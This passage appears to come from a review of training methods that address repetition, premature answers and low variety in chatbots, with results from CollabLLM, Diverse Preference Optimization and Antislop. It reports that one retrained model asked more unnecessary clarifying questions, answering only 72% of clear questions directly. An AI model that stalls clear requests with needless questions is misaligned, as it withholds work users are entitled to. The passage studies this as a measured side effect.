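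In the human study, 201 people wrote documents with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while CollabLLM's rose. People still complained about repetition. One said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over," and another said CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

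On a separate test, the retrained model asked for clarification of 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked more unnecessary questions, answering only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* tested CollabLLM's training on sharded instructions and found that it did not help. Scores fell slightly, from 22.3% to 21.4% on code and from 44.3% to 43.3% on math. The simulated users were going to reveal every piece anyway, so the model gained little by asking questions, and it still had to revise its earlier answers.

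### Rewarding variety

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes preference training to encourage variety. The method generates many replies to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. Ordinary direct preference optimization would train the chatbot to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one. This method instead trains it to prefer the most unusual of the high-scoring replies to the most common of the low-scoring ones.

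In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to list five words for a story with a given title. Their method produced 74.6% more variety than ordinary preference optimization, but its quality score from a reward model was 6.4% lower. This tradeoff depends on the range of scores that counts as "high", because a wider range admits more unusual but weaker replies.

In another task, the model invented characters, and every reply in the required format earned the same reward. The rewards didn't depend on human preferences, but ordinary preference training still reduced variety. In 10,000 attempts, the original model gave about 1,390 different first names, though fewer than half of the attempts had the right format. After ordinary training, nearly all attempts had the right format, but they contained only about 1,160 different names. The new method produced about 5,190. Typicality bias therefore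 isn't necessary for a loss of variety, although it may still contribute in ordinary RLHF.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards variety during reinforcement learning by multiplying a reply's quality score by a measure of how many other replies to the same prompt differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun, those two each differ from two of the other jokes, while the remaining two each differ from all three. The table gives the number of distinct replies to a prompt and how often GPT-4o preferred the model's replies to a reference model's on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following.

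| Training | 8B: distinct replies | Preferred | 70B: distinct replies | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality reward | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Quality and variety | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The quality reward reduced variety in both models, but much more in the smaller one. This loss is stronger evidence about the cause than the recovery that followed. GX-Chen and colleagues saw almost no loss of variety with a different model and reward on prompts from the same collection, so the effect depends on the training setup. The two trained versions also differed in how the program scaled rewards, so the variety term may not explain the whole difference between them.

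One example shows that more variety isn't always better. A user asks for one place to buy a wallet, with no explanation. Before retraining, the 70B model answers "Amazon" in all four attempts. Afterward, it suggests three different shops in four attempts but adds a long justification each time.

These experiments compare separate replies to the same prompt, so they don't measure repetition within a conversation. Like Verbalized Sampling, they show that a model can give more varied replies, but such a model could still repeat a recommendation the user has rejected.

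### Suppressing overused phrases

*Antislop* describes two ways to remove stock phrases. One, a sampler, checks the text as the model writes it. When a listed phrase appears, the program returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The setting s runs from 0 to 1. With s at 0.2, a probability of 0.99 for "tapestry" falls to 0.0099. In an essay about tapestries, the next most likely word might have a probability of only 0.0005, so the sampler still allows "tapestry". The sampler can remove every listed phrase, but with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 items it reduced generation speed by 69% to 96%.

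The other method changes the model's weights. Each training example stops just before a listed phrase, and the model learns to prefer several suitable alternatives to the phrase's first token. A penalty keeps the scores of unrelated tokens close to their original values. The results below are for Gemma 3 12B and a list of 4,000 items.

| Training | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality | Long-story quality |
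|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| *Antislop* method | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 |
| Direct preference optimization | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 |

With a shorter list, the reduction was 89% for Mistral Small but only 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, which was more prone to repetition and other defects after this kind of training. The models' vocabulary remained about as varied as before, with one measure of variety staying between 95% and 102% of its original value.

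In the long-story test, models wrote about 30,000 tokens over several turns. The test measured writing quality, and no user rejected a suggestion or changed a requirement. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the results, and the researchers call for human ratings in future work.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Target | Result | Not tested in these experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching single-message answers | Accuracy over several turns | 75–100% of the gap recovered on math | Models above 14B; open-ended conversation |
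| Rewarding a refusal to guess | Premature answers | Share of single-message performance kept by a 1.7B model rose from 58.8% to 71.9% | Open-ended conversation |
| Rewarding later effects | Failure to ask useful questions | Small gains in simulations; higher satisfaction among people | Larger models; use over weeks |
| Rewarding variety | Similar replies to one prompt | More distinct replies, with equal or slightly lower quality in one method and higher quality in the other | Repetition between turns |
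| Suppressing listed phrases | Stock wording | 66–92% fewer phrases after training | Human ratings; ordinary conversation |

A remedy for one fault may make another worse. A model that learns to wait may ask for missing information in four replies in a row, which improves its accuracy but raises its tactic stickiness. Varying the wording of those requests, as Chen and colleagues did in their training examples, wouldn't reduce the stickiness. Measuring accuracy, stock phrases and stickiness in the same retrained model would show whether the remedies conflict.
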